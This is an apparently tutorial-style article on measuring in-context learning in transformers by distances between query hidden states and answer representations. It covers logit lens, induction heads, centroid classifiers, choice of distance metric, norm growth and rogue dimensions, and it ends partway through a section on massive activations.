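# Measuring in-context learning by the distance between query and answer representations in transformers

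## In-context learning and the hidden states of a transformer

In-context learning is the improvement of a language model on a task because of examples in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights. For instance, a model often answers a question better when the prompt includes a few worked examples before it. Ordinary training instead compares the model's output with the right answer and adjusts billions of weights to make the next output slightly better.

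In-context learning became widely known with GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI introduced in the 2020 paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. The paper calls the worked examples in a prompt demonstrations and classifies prompts by how many they contain. The last input in the prompt, which has no answer yet, is the query. A zero-shot prompt has an instruction but no demonstrations, a one-shot prompt has one demonstration, and a few-shot prompt has as many as fit, typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3. The gain from demonstrations can be modest. On CoQA, a benchmark of conversational questions, GPT-3's F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, rose from 81.5 zero-shot to 84.0 with one demonstration and 85.0 with several.

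Researchers also use the term in a broader sense, which doesn't require a query or a right answer as the few-shot sense does. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, measure in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, whether or not the text contains a task. They caution that another name for it, metalearning, implies that the model learns a new ability, when it might only be locating one it already had. Which of the two happens probably depends on the task. A model trained on a large part of the internet can probably recognize praise before it sees two film reviews in a prompt. But Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, gave models of three to four billion parameters demonstrations in which pleasant sentences were labelled "foo" and unpleasant ones "bar", and the models labelled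 new sentences accordingly. The models could not have learned that mapping in training, so they had to get it from the prompt.

*The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2023) surveys explanations that treat in-context learning as regression, as a hidden form of gradient descent, as Bayesian inference, and as the work of identifiable parts inside the network. Distance measures are closest to the last of these because they start from particular vectors inside the model. Following one prompt through the model shows where those vectors come from.

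### One prompt, one vector per token

Take a prompt with two demonstrations and a query:

```
The plot dragged badly. Sentiment: negative
A joy from start to finish. Sentiment: positive
I like this movie. Sentiment:
```

The model first splits this prompt into about thirty tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A lookup table then gives each token a starting vector, called its embedding. Each layer of the network updates every token's vector, and the vector after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer.

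Layers do not replace the vector. They add to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream and describe it as a channel through which the layers communicate. Writing $h_\ell$ for a token's hidden state after layer $\ell$,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell ,$$

where $a_\ell$ comes from the layer's attention heads and $m_\ell$ from its MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on each token's vector separately. The vectors have hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. GPT-3 has 96 layers. Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model from Meta, has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, according to *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), which makes 1,024 heads.

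Attention heads are the only parts that carry information from one token to another. At token $i$, a head computes a set of weights $A_{ij}$ over the tokens $j$ up to and including $i$. The weights sum to one, and people say that the head "attends to" the tokens where they are large. The head then reads something from each of those tokens' vectors, averages the results with these weights, and adds the outcome to token $i$:

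$$\text{head output at } i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, h_j .$$

Here $W_V$ and $W_O$ are matrices fixed by training, and the formula omits normalisation. The weights come from comparing a vector computed at token $i$, called its query vector, with a vector computed at each token $j$, called its key. (This use of "query" has nothing specifically to do with the query at the end of the prompt.) Elhage and colleagues stress that the operation separates into two parts, with one set of matrices determining where a head reads from and another determining what it moves.

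A token's vector can depend only on that token and earlier ones, so only the tokens after the third review can have vectors that depend on all three reviews and both labels. The last of these tokens is the final colon, and the model predicts the answer from its hidden state, the query state. When the model processes the third line alone, with no demonstrations, the final colon starts from the same embedding, apart from any signal for its position. Any effect of the demonstrations on its vector must therefore come through attention, either directly or through the other tokens of the query. Subtracting the zero-shot query state from the few-shot query state at the same layer gives the displacement that the added context produced.

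### From the query state to a probability

After the last layer $L$ the model normalises the query state, which mostly means rescaling it to a standard size. It then takes the dot product of the result with one output vector for each token in the vocabulary, the token's unembedding vector. If $u_v$ is the unembedding vector of token $v$, the score or logit of that token is

$$z_v = u_v \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h_L), \qquad p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}} .$$

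The second formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one over the whole vocabulary. *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025), the source of the movie query, gives the same formula but leaves the normalisation implicit.

For a choice between two labels, the denominator cancels:

$$\log \frac{p(\text{positive})}{p(\text{negative})} = (u_{\text{positive}} - u_{\text{negative}}) \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h_L) .$$

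If "positive" has a logit of 5 and "negative" a logit of 3, "positive" is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable as "negative", whatever the other logits are. Only the component of the query state along the difference between the two unembedding vectors affects this ratio. The other tokens still affect the model's answer. Without demonstrations, nothing in the text specifies the label words, so much of the probability may be on "great" or "5/5".

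Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so the final logit is a linear function of the sum of the layers' outputs, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Once the scale of the final normalisation is fixed, one can split the logit into a contribution from each part of the network. Gao and Gao did this for their labelling prompts, and the contributions of all heads and MLPs added up to within 0.05 nats of the model's own answer logit (a nat is the unit of a natural logarithm, so the lead of 2 above would be 2 nats). No single head contributed more than 0.2 nats directly, so an answer logit of 1.3 nats had to draw on at least seven heads. This suggests that, at least in that setting, the query state reaches its final position through many small additions.

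### Reading an earlier layer with the logit lens

Nothing prevents a researcher from applying the output step early. Take the query state after some middle layer, normalise it, and use the same unembedding vectors:

$$z_v^{(\ell)} = u_v \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h_\ell) .$$

This is the logit lens. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, spells out the normalisation step, which short descriptions often skip: a state that has not already passed through a normalisation layer has to do so before the dot product. On the sentiment prompt one might see filler words on top in the early layers, then both label words rising, then "positive" pulling ahead. (That is an invented reading, but a typical sort of picture.)

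The lens can work because each layer adds its update to the hidden state it receives. The final state therefore equals the state at layer $\ell$ plus all later updates, and *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes the lens as setting those updates to zero. On GPT-2, the model used in the original 2020 work, the decoded distributions converged more or less steadily on the final answer. For BLOOM and OPT 125M, however, the 2023 paper found that the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. Its remedy is the tuned lens, which applies a small trained correction at each layer before decoding.

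One reason for such failures is that a middle layer may hold its information in a different format from the one the output step expects. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this limitation and a more basic one, which is that the lens is correlational. A token can rank first at layer 10 and lose its place later, and later layers can rely on information that never appears as a top-ranked token (*PatchLens*, 2026). *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites some direct evidence of the latter from an experiment by Nadaf with function vectors, which are vectors taken from a model's activity on demonstrations and inserted elsewhere to induce the task. In 5 of 72 cases, they steered the output although the logit lens, the tuned lens and a small trained probe had all failed to decode the answer. Five cases are few, but failing to decode information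 with the lens is still weak evidence that the information is missing. A logit-lens score already measures closeness, as the dot product between a query state and an unembedding vector, so any distance measure built on it inherits these weaknesses.

### Induction heads and previous-token heads

Induction heads are the most studied of the heads that might carry a label to the last colon. Elhage and colleagues found them in two-layer transformers without MLPs. After [A][B] ... [A], these heads predict that the next token is likely to be [B]. For example, if a text has mentioned "Marta Quill" once, a second "Marta" makes "Quill" more probable.

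The rule takes two heads in different layers:

1. A previous-token head attends, at every token, to the token just before it and copies information from there. The vector at "Quill" now also holds a trace of "Marta".
2. At the second "Marta", the induction head compares the current token with the traces left throughout the text. The match is at "Quill", because that is where the trace sits. The head copies the identity of "Quill" to the current position, and the logit of "Quill" goes up.

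A one-layer model cannot do this, since the second step needs the result of the first. The rule also does not depend on which tokens A and B are. Olsson and colleagues therefore defined an induction head as one that, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises its probability. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism* scored every head of Llama-3-8B on just the attention part of this definition. About 3% of the heads, or roughly thirty, scored 0.3 or more, and some reached 0.98.

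Applied literally to the sentiment prompt, the rule produces a tie. The current token is a colon, and of the two earlier "Sentiment:" colons, one precedes "negative" and the other "positive". To favour "positive", the match has to depend on what the vectors hold about the reviews. Olsson and colleagues proposed a fuzzy version of the rule, in which the earlier A only has to resemble the present one, though they rated their evidence for large models as mostly correlational. Whether these heads are responsible for classification needs separate tests. Copying does seem to happen at the level of meaning as well as of tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) describe concept-level induction heads that copy whole words or phrases. When they switched off the token-level heads, models paraphrased passages that they would otherwise have copied verbatim.

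### The distance claim

The claim behind the distance measures can now be put in one line: demonstrations bring the query state closer to a representation of the right answer. In symbols, with $r_y$ for a vector that represents the right answer $y$ and $d$ for some distance,

$$d\big(h_\ell^{\text{few-shot}},\, r_y\big) \;<\; d\big(h_\ell^{\text{zero-shot}},\, r_y\big) .$$

The claim that the query state lies closer to the right answer than to the wrong one can't be tested until someone specifies the two vectors, the layer and the distance. The vector for the right answer might be the label's unembedding vector, an average of query states that share the label, or something else. With labels like "foo", a vector for the word and a vector for pleasantness are different targets. The claim may also hold at the last layer and fail at layer 10. At the last layer, with unembedding vectors and dot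 products, saying that the query state lies closer to "positive" than to "negative" only repeats that the model gives "positive" the higher probability. At earlier layers, or with answer vectors from another source, the claim could be false even when the model gives the right answer the higher probability.

Movement of the query state is also poor evidence of in-context learning by itself, because any text placed before the query will move it. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) compared demonstrations with random text in 12 models and concluded that prompt length causes most of the change that others might read as distortion of the representations. The rest of the change came from the prompt's content and was useful for the task. A claim based on distance therefore needs a control for prompt length as well as a zero-shot baseline.

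No single paper seems to have founded this line of thought. Several groups have arrived at versions of it, which differ enough that evidence for one is at best partial evidence for another. Yang and colleagues ask whether, across a set of queries, the direction that separates positive from negative ones comes to match the difference between the two labels' unembedding vectors. *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a model that finds the demonstrations' label tokens whose vectors resemble the query state and copies their content into it. Work on task vectors treats the demonstrations as supplying a shift that many queries share.

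If a measure of this kind proved reliable, it would show a model adapting to a task before it answers. Accuracy only measures whether each final answer is right, and a wrong answer can have different causes. Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) distinguish two in *The Geometry of Prompting*. The hidden states of different classes may be too tangled for any simple readout to tell apart, or they may be well separated along a direction that the model's output step does not use. In the second case, the query state already contains the information the model needs to answer correctly, and a good measure could detect it layers before the wrong word appears.

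## Choosing the query vector and the answer vector

Most studies represent the query by the query state, taken at the final colon in the film-review prompt. The model predicts its answer from that position, which makes it seem the obvious choice. But a colon means nothing by itself, so one might expect the states at the review's own words, or at a label, to represent the review better.

### Which token stands for the query

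*Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* compared hidden states at different token positions in Llama 3 70B with reference vectors from BGE M3, a model that turns a whole sentence into one vector. The researchers took 512 texts from each of six classification datasets and placed each text between some demonstrations and its own label. They recorded the hidden states at several tokens after every layer.

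The coordinates of two different models have nothing to do with each other, so the researchers compared neighbours instead of vectors. For text $i$, let $N_i$ be the 64 texts closest to it by cosine similarity in Llama's hidden states, and $M_i$ the 64 closest in BGE M3's vectors. The score is the share of neighbours in common,

$$s_i = \frac{|N_i \cap M_i|}{64},$$

averaged over all texts. If 24 of the 64 neighbours match, the score is 0.375. Two unrelated sets of vectors would score about 64/512, or 0.125.

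The token just before the label scored best. Its score rose over roughly the first 28 of the model's 80 layers and stayed high afterwards. More demonstrations raised it further. Without demonstrations, the model encoded texts worse when they were harder for it to predict, but this correlation disappeared with eight demonstrations.

The label token scored well above chance at layer 0, before the model had processed any context. This is because every "positive" token starts from the same embedding, which makes texts with the same label neighbours, and BGE M3 also groups texts by label. With two equally common labels, this alone would give an expected score of 64/256, or 0.25. The residual stream carries the shared embedding into later layers, where it inflates the label token's score as well.

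This result appears to conflict with an earlier account. In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) argued that the label words in the demonstrations gather information in early layers and that the last token extracts it from them in later layers. They tested GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). When they stopped the label words from attending to anything before them in the first five layers, the models' answers changed a lot. Doing the same in the last five layers, or to random other words, had little effect. They also replaced the demonstrations with stored hidden states. When they stored the states of the label words and of formatting words such as "Sentiment:", GPT-J's accuracy was 55.6%, compared with 56.8% with the full text. When they used random other words in place of the label words, accuracy fell to 31.5%.

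So the label words matter, but Wang and colleagues cut them off from all the preceding tokens, including the colon, so their test can't show whether a label collects information from the review directly or through the colon. *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit* supports the route through the colon. In Llama 3 8B, cutting the links from the demonstration texts to their colons lowered accuracy by 30.6 points from 68.6%, while cutting as many random links lowered it by 1.6 points. If label words took their information straight from the text, the first cut should have done little harm. However, cutting the links from the colons to the labels lowered accuracy by only 3.4 points, so the route through the colon to the label can't be the full explanation either.

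Bai, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*, tested which demonstration tokens the query needs to attend to. Llama 2 7B averaged 36.0% on six datasets in their zero-shot condition. Letting the query attend to the demonstrations' content words added 1.9 points, stopwords and punctuation added 23.4, and template words such as "Answer:" added 31.3. These results suggest that content words affect the query mostly through the template words, stopwords and punctuation around them. The experiment doesn't show that a model can do without the label tokens, because the query could always attend to them.

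The available evidence suggests that the final colon is a good choice for the query vector. States of the same query are more similar when the query appears at nearby positions in the prompt, which is another reason to control for prompt length. The final token should also be the same in every condition, because its identity can affect the answer. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, replacing the colons with "@" left accuracy almost unchanged at 91.4%, but replacing them with "hello" lowered it to 78.9% and with "positive" to 71.5%.

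### Five vectors for the answer

The answer is harder, because each candidate vector turns the distance claim into a different claim.

| Answer representation | Claim that it tests |
|---|---|
| Unembedding vector of the label | Demonstrations move the query state towards making the model output that word |
| Hidden state of the same label in a demonstration | The query state comes to resemble what the model holds at examples with the same answer |
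| Centroid of other queries with that label | The model groups queries by their answer, whatever word it would output |
| Hidden state of the correct answer, appended to the query | The query state already resembles the state that follows once the answer is there |
| Few-shot query state | Some other change to the model or its input has the effect that demonstrations have |

The label's unembedding vector is the most directly tied to the model's output, since the model uses it to compute the label's logit. But it represents only one word. If a model is about to output "great" for a positive review, its query state may be far from the unembedding vector of "positive" even though the model has classified the sentiment correctly.

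The hidden state of a label token in a demonstration combines the meaning of the label with information about the text before it. *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit* trained a classifier on the hidden states at the colons and applied it to those at the labels. The classifier could still detect the class of the preceding text, even when the label was wrong. This makes the label's hidden state a plausible target for a model that looks up similar examples. However, the similarity between query and label states may exist only in a small part of the space. Over the whole vector, the query state was hardly more similar to the correct labels' states than to the others. Some individual attention heads, which compare only a low-dimensional projection of the vectors, picked out the correct labels much better. A distance over all dimensions could therefore miss a similarity that the model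 uses.

Distances between label tokens can also indicate which labels a model will confuse. Wang and colleagues compared the key vectors that GPT2-XL computes at the label words on TREC, a dataset of questions labeled by the type of answer they require. Based on these distances, "Description" and "Entity" were the most confusable pair, and they were also the pair the model confused most.

### Why an appended answer leaks

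To get a state for the correct answer in the context of the query, a researcher can add "positive" after the final colon, run the model, and take the hidden state at the new token. This doesn't affect the hidden state at the colon, which comes earlier. But the new token's vector starts from the embedding of "positive", so a classifier could identify the correct label from it even if the review were empty. High accuracy at that token would only show that the researcher had typed the answer in. *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit* left label tokens out of its main classification test for this reason.

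Some of the problem remains even if the appended state is used only as a target. Few-shot prompts contain the label words, and attention heads copy label identities to the final colon. The few-shot query state may therefore move towards any vector that encodes the word "positive", including the appended one, whatever the review says. A sensible control is to append the wrong label too, keep both labels equally common in the demonstrations, and test whether the query state moves closer to the right label's state than to the wrong label's. The ordinary meaning of a label can also make its vector resemble the text's, and arbitrary labels such as "A" and "B" help with this.

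### The few-shot state as a target

If the target is the few-shot query state, the few-shot prompt is at distance zero from it by definition, so the distance claim is true but uninformative. This target is more useful for comparing the few-shot prompt with another method, such as training. *Exploring the Relationship between In-Context Learning and Instruction Tuning* (2023) compared the state that demonstrations produce with the state of a model trained on the same demonstrations. The two states had a similarity of about 0.9, while each had a similarity of almost zero to the state produced without demonstrations or training.

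Another method is to copy activity from a few-shot prompt into a prompt without examples and see how the model's answer changes. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) did this with prompts that followed either an ABA rule, where the first item returns, or an ABB rule, where the second item repeats. Without examples, the model followed the ABA rule 1% of the time and the ABB rule 8%. The researchers copied the outputs of 16 of the model's 208 attention heads from the query position of a ten-example prompt into the same position of the prompt without examples. Accuracy rose to 56% for ABA and 73% for ABB. The same prompt without examples produced A or B depending on which rule the ten-example prompt followed, so the copied outputs must have carried the rule.

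For some tasks, the few-shot query state is a poor stand-in for what the model has learned from the prompt, because much of that information is at other tokens. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism*, copied the whole state at the last token of a few-shot prompt into a LLaMA-7B run that lacked useful demonstrations. The patched model named the capitals of countries as well as a model with real demonstrations did. But it stayed near chance on a rule that had to be worked out from several examples (answer 1 if a string has more than five characters, otherwise 0). Patching the states at the demonstrations' answer positions instead restored much of the performance.

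A simpler objection is that the few-shot state may be wrong. If the model answers a few-shot prompt incorrectly, getting closer to that state means getting closer to the wrong answer.

### Centroids against the output head

Centroids avoid the need to choose a word. Collect prompts whose queries have known labels, record the query state $h_i$ for each, and average the states that share a label:

$$c_y = \frac{1}{n_y} \sum_{i:\, y_i = y} h_i .$$

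A new query then gets the label of the nearest centroid, $\hat{y} = \arg\min_y \lVert h - c_y \rVert$. With two labels, the boundary is the flat surface halfway between the centroids. This nearest-centroid rule is about the simplest classifier for hidden states, which helps here because a more powerful one might compute the answer itself.

Centroids and unembedding vectors can disagree about the same queries. Suppose that, in two dimensions, positive queries have states around (2, 3), negative queries have states around (2, 1), and the unembedding vector for "positive" minus the one for "negative" is (1, 0). Every state has a dot product of about 2 with this difference, so the model's output step favours "positive" for all of them. But the centroids differ in the second coordinate, so assigning each query to the nearest centroid separates the two classes almost perfectly.

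Something like this seems to happen in real models. *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit* took query states from Llama 3 70B with four demonstrations and classified them both ways, with the following average accuracies on its six datasets:

| Query state taken from | Output head | Nearest centroid |
|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 66.19% | 83.24% |
| Layer 34 of 80 | 49.29% | 84.27% |

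Random guessing would give 32.5%. The query states in each row are the same, and only the answer representation differs. Accuracy rises another 17 points after layer 34 when measured with the unembedding vectors. With centroids, the queries are already sorted by class at that layer, and the remaining 46 layers add nothing. Both results can be true if the later layers mainly turn a class into a word. The gap varies, though. On SST-2, the output head of the smaller Llama 3 8B could decode nearly all answers from about layer 18.

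This comparison can be criticised as unfair, because the centroid classifier learned from 256 labelled examples and the output head had only the demonstrations. *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* (2024), the source of this use of centroids, tested six models on ten datasets and gave every method that needs calibration 16 labelled examples per class. In an additional test on TREC, which has six classes, Llama 3 8B had a macro-F1 (an F1 score averaged equally over the classes) of 16.8 with its output head. Three methods that rescale the label probabilities reached between 18 and 20, and centroids of hidden states reached 71.6. Centroids computed in the same way from the output probabilities of the whole vocabulary reached 46.1. So labelled data and the use of the whole vocabulary probably explain a good part of the gain, and the hidden states explain the rest.

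Centroids don't always score higher than the output head. On a hate-speech dataset in which 87% of the examples belong to one class, the same model scored 24.0 with the output head and 20.7 with centroids.

How much labelled data the centroids need depends on the purpose. With OPT-2.7B, a model from Meta, one labelled example per class was enough to beat the other methods on average, and more examples improved the results further. For a distance measure, the examples must also be separate from the queries being tested. If a centroid averages 16 states and one of them is the query's, the centroid will be closer to the query than it would be otherwise.

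A more awkward limitation is that a centroid is specific to the dataset and prompt used to estimate it. The 2024 paper estimated centroids for "positive", "neutral" and "negative" on one dataset and used them on another. Between restaurant reviews and laptop reviews, centroids from the other dataset improved on the output head by 21 to 29 points, compared with 37 to 39 for a dataset's own centroids. For pairs that involved financial news or tweets, the gain was always below 10 points and sometimes negative. A "positive" centroid estimated from restaurant reviews therefore represents positive restaurant reviews in that prompt format more than positive sentiment in general.

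The number of demonstrations also matters, which complicates any comparison of zero-shot and few-shot states. On one-demonstration prompts about news topics, centroids from prompts without demonstrations worked as well as centroids from matching one-demonstration prompts (a gain of 42 points against 41). On financial news, they gained nothing, while the matching centroids gained 17 points. If a researcher computes centroids only from few-shot prompts, zero-shot states may look distant just because they come from a different kind of prompt. It is safer to compute centroids separately for each condition and to state which ones a reported distance uses.

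### Answers of several tokens, and answers with no fixed form

Choosing the two vectors is easiest when the answer is a single token, and researchers often arrange for it to be. Yang and colleagues assume one-token labels in their theory. *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit* uses the word "short" for TREC's abbreviation class. Wang and colleagues kept "Abbreviation" and used its first token, which is reasonable as long as no other label begins with the same token. This approach would fail for "New York" and "New Delhi", which share their first token.

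With a longer answer $y_1, \dots, y_m$ to a prompt $x$, the model computes its probability one token at a time:

$$\log p(y_1, \dots, y_m \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}) .$$

The model produces each token of an answer like "New Delhi" from a different hidden state, so there is no single query state for the whole answer. One can measure closeness at each step, but every state after the first already has part of the answer in its context. Once "New" is in the prompt, the model needs much less from the demonstrations to produce "Delhi".

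Averaging is the usual way to represent several tokens with one vector. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) does this for nouns that span more than one token, though to steer a model rather than to measure distances. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) instead searches for a single vector that makes a small GPT-2 model assign the highest probability to a whole sequence. Such a vector can represent a long answer, but the search may find one that no prompt would produce in the model, and then a large distance from it would mean little. Centroids are a more natural choice when the answers form a fixed set, because they average query states and don't depend on how many tokens a label has.

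An open-ended request, such as one for advice, has many good replies that start with different words, so there is no fixed set of labels to average over and no single word whose unembedding vector can serve as the answer vector. Researchers can instead compare the model's token-by-token predictions with and without demonstrations. *Take Off the Training Wheels Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment* (2025) found that demonstrations changed the predicted distributions at the separator tokens and the first tokens of the reply, while the distributions at later tokens were much the same. If that holds generally, the effect of demonstrations should appear mainly at the start of the reply. This comparison measures only how much the predictions changed, so someone still has to judge whether the reply improved.

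## Choosing a distance and relating it to the model's prediction

A distance reduces the query vector and the answer vector to one number. Researchers commonly use Euclidean distance, cosine similarity, the dot product or the logit margin, and these can give conflicting results for the same query state. A state can move closer to the right label's vector while the model still gives the wrong answer.

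### Four measures of closeness

Let $h$ be a query state with $d$ coordinates and $r_y$ the vector that stands for answer $y$. The three general measures are

$$\lVert h - r_y \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d} (h_i - r_{y,i})^2}, \qquad h \cdot r_y = \sum_{i=1}^{d} h_i\, r_{y,i}, \qquad \cos(h, r_y) = \frac{h \cdot r_y}{\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert r_y \rVert} .$$

The Euclidean distance between the query and answer vectors is small when they are close. The dot product and the cosine similarity are large when the vectors point the same way. The cosine similarity depends only on the angle between the vectors, while the dot product also depends on their lengths, or norms.

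If $r_y$ is the label's unembedding vector $u_y$ and $h$ has passed through the final normalisation, the dot product is the label's logit $z_y$. The logit margin compares the right label $y$ with its strongest rival:

$$m = z_y - \max_{y' \neq y} z_{y'} .$$

The margin is positive exactly when the model prefers the right label to every other label. Expanding the squared Euclidean distance shows how it relates to the logit:

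$$\lVert h - u_y \rVert^2 = \lVert h \rVert^2 + \lVert u_y \rVert^2 - 2\, h \cdot u_y .$$

Only the last term contains the logit. For a single state and two labels A and B, the term $\lVert h \rVert^2$ cancels:

$$\lVert h - u_B \rVert^2 - \lVert h - u_A \rVert^2 = 2\,(z_A - z_B) + \lVert u_B \rVert^2 - \lVert u_A \rVert^2 .$$

If the two label vectors have the same norm, the nearer one always has the higher logit. If $u_B$ has a larger norm, B can have the higher logit even though A is nearer. When we compare two states, such as a zero-shot and a few-shot one, $\lVert u_A \rVert^2$ cancels but $\lVert h \rVert^2$ does not, so a state can get closer to A just because its norm shrinks.

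### An example in two dimensions

Suppose the label vectors are A = (2, 0) and B = (0, 2), and A is correct. Ignoring normalisation for now, take a zero-shot state of (3, 4) and two states that demonstrations might produce:

| State | Distance to A | Cosine with A | Logit of A | Logit of B | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), zero-shot | 4.12 | 0.60 | 6 | 8 | −2 | B |
| (1, 1.2) | 1.56 | 0.64 | 2 | 2.4 | −0.4 | B |
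| (6, 4) | 5.66 | 0.83 | 12 | 8 | 4 | A |

Moving from (3, 4) to (1, 1.2) cuts the distance to A by more than half, but the model still answers B. Moving to (6, 4) instead increases the distance and corrects the answer. A researcher who measured only the distance to A would wrongly conclude that the demonstrations worked in the first case and not in the second.

The cosine ranks these three states sensibly, but it also depends on the label vectors having equal norms. If B is (0, 4) instead, the state (6, 4) has a cosine of 0.83 with A and 0.55 with B, and its distance is 5.66 from A and 6 from B. It is closer to A by both measures, but the logits are 12 for A and 16 for B, so the model answers B.

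### Norms that grow with depth

In a real model, the norm of the hidden state changes a lot between layers. An update $\Delta$ changes the squared norm to

$$\lVert h + \Delta \rVert^2 = \lVert h \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta \rVert^2 + 2\, h \cdot \Delta ,$$

which is smaller than before only if the update points far enough against the existing state. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) concludes that addition alone biases the residual stream towards growth.

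How much the norm grows depends on the model. The 2023 forum post *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* reports growth of about 4.5% per layer in GPT2-XL, or roughly a factor of eight over the model's 48 layers. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) found growth by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base across the layers it analysed, but only 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B.

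Growth of this kind inflates raw distances. If a state doubles from (3, 4) to (6, 8), its distance from A = (2, 0) rises from 4.12 to 8.94, but its direction stays the same, so the logits computed after normalisation are exactly the same. A partly similar pattern appears in Llama 3.1 70B. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) ran the model on ten maths problems and compared each layer's update with the state it modified. In much of the first half of the network, the updates pointed partly against the existing state. From about the middle onwards they pointed partly along it, and they were smaller relative to it until the last few layers.

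When a state is much longer than the answer vector, the distance between them also depends mostly on the state's norm, which has nothing to do with the answer. For example, if a state has a norm of 200 and every unembedding vector has a norm of 1 (invented numbers), the distance is between 199 and 201 for every label.

### Measuring after normalisation

The usual normalisation in recent models is RMSNorm, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write as

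$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\; \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert} .$$

In practice the model also multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale. One can move these scales into the unembedding vectors without changing any logit. Every normalised state $\hat h$ then has the norm $\sqrt d$, and the expansion simplifies to

$$\lVert \hat h - u_y \rVert^2 = d + \lVert u_y \rVert^2 - 2 z_y .$$

Now the state gets closer to a label's vector exactly when that label's logit rises. In the two-dimensional example, the distances to A after normalising are 1.61 for (3, 4), 1.54 for (1, 1.2) and 1.14 for (6, 4), so the state with the right answer is the closest.

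Normalising the state does not help when the label vectors have unequal norms. With B = (0, 4), the normalised version of (6, 4) is closer to A (1.14) than to B (3.42), but the model still answers B. A falling distance to A also doesn't guarantee a better answer, since the logit of B may rise at the same time. The margin avoids both problems.

At a middle layer, one can apply the final normalisation early, as the logit lens does, or use the normalisation that the next attention or MLP block applies to its input. Either seems better than the raw state for most purposes, because the blocks operate on normalised inputs. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) infers from this that very large norms have a limited direct role in what the blocks compute. The norm still has an indirect role, since the same update changes the direction of a state less when the state's norm is large.

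### Shared directions and rogue dimensions

Cosine similarity removes the effect of the norm, but it can hide differences between states when they all share a large component. For example, the states (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, although they are opposite in the only coordinate that differs.

Hidden states often point in similar directions. Kawin Ethayarajh proposed measuring this by the average cosine similarity between the states of randomly chosen tokens. A high average is called anisotropy. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, applied the measure to GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, all with 768 coordinates per state. The average cosine was 0.885 in GPT-2's final layer and 0.981 in layer 11 of XLNet. In two older models that give each word one fixed vector, the averages were only 0.13 and 0.10.

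The cosine is a sum over coordinates, so Timkey and van Schijndel could calculate how much each one contributes:

$$\cos(u, v) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert} .$$

Three coordinates contributed about 97% of the average cosine similarity in GPT-2's final layer, and one coordinate contributed over 99% in layer 11 of XLNet. Such coordinates are called rogue dimensions. In XLNet's final layer, one rogue dimension had a mean of 180, while the other coordinates averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. Two states that both had a value of 180 in that dimension but were otherwise unrelated would have a cosine similarity of about 0.99.

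A large coordinate that never changed would be fairly harmless, because it would push every cosine towards 1 but the other coordinates would still determine which pairs are more similar. To test whether the dominant coordinates were harmless in this way, Timkey and van Schijndel removed them and measured how well the new cosines predicted the original ones. In the input embeddings of GPT-2, removing three coordinates made almost no difference ($r^2$ = 0.996). After they removed the same number from its final layer, the new cosines explained only 23% of the variance in the original ones. In XLNet's final layer, removing a single coordinate left only 3% explained. They reached similar conclusions for Euclidean distance.

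A cosine between two late-layer states may depend almost entirely on a few coordinates, which is a problem because the model mostly doesn't rely on them. When Timkey and van Schijndel set the dominant coordinates to zero in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the predicted distributions over words barely changed. The mismatch between these coordinates' influence on the cosine and on the predictions was smaller in BERT. These "rogue dimensions" responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text, so a cosine dominated by them would be a poor measure of in-context learning.

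### Massive activations

Newer models have a related problem at particular tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, looked for values above 100 that were also about 1,000 times the median size in the same hidden state. On short sentences in LLaMA2-7B, they found at most four such values among roughly 40,000. The largest was 2,622, while the median was 0.2.

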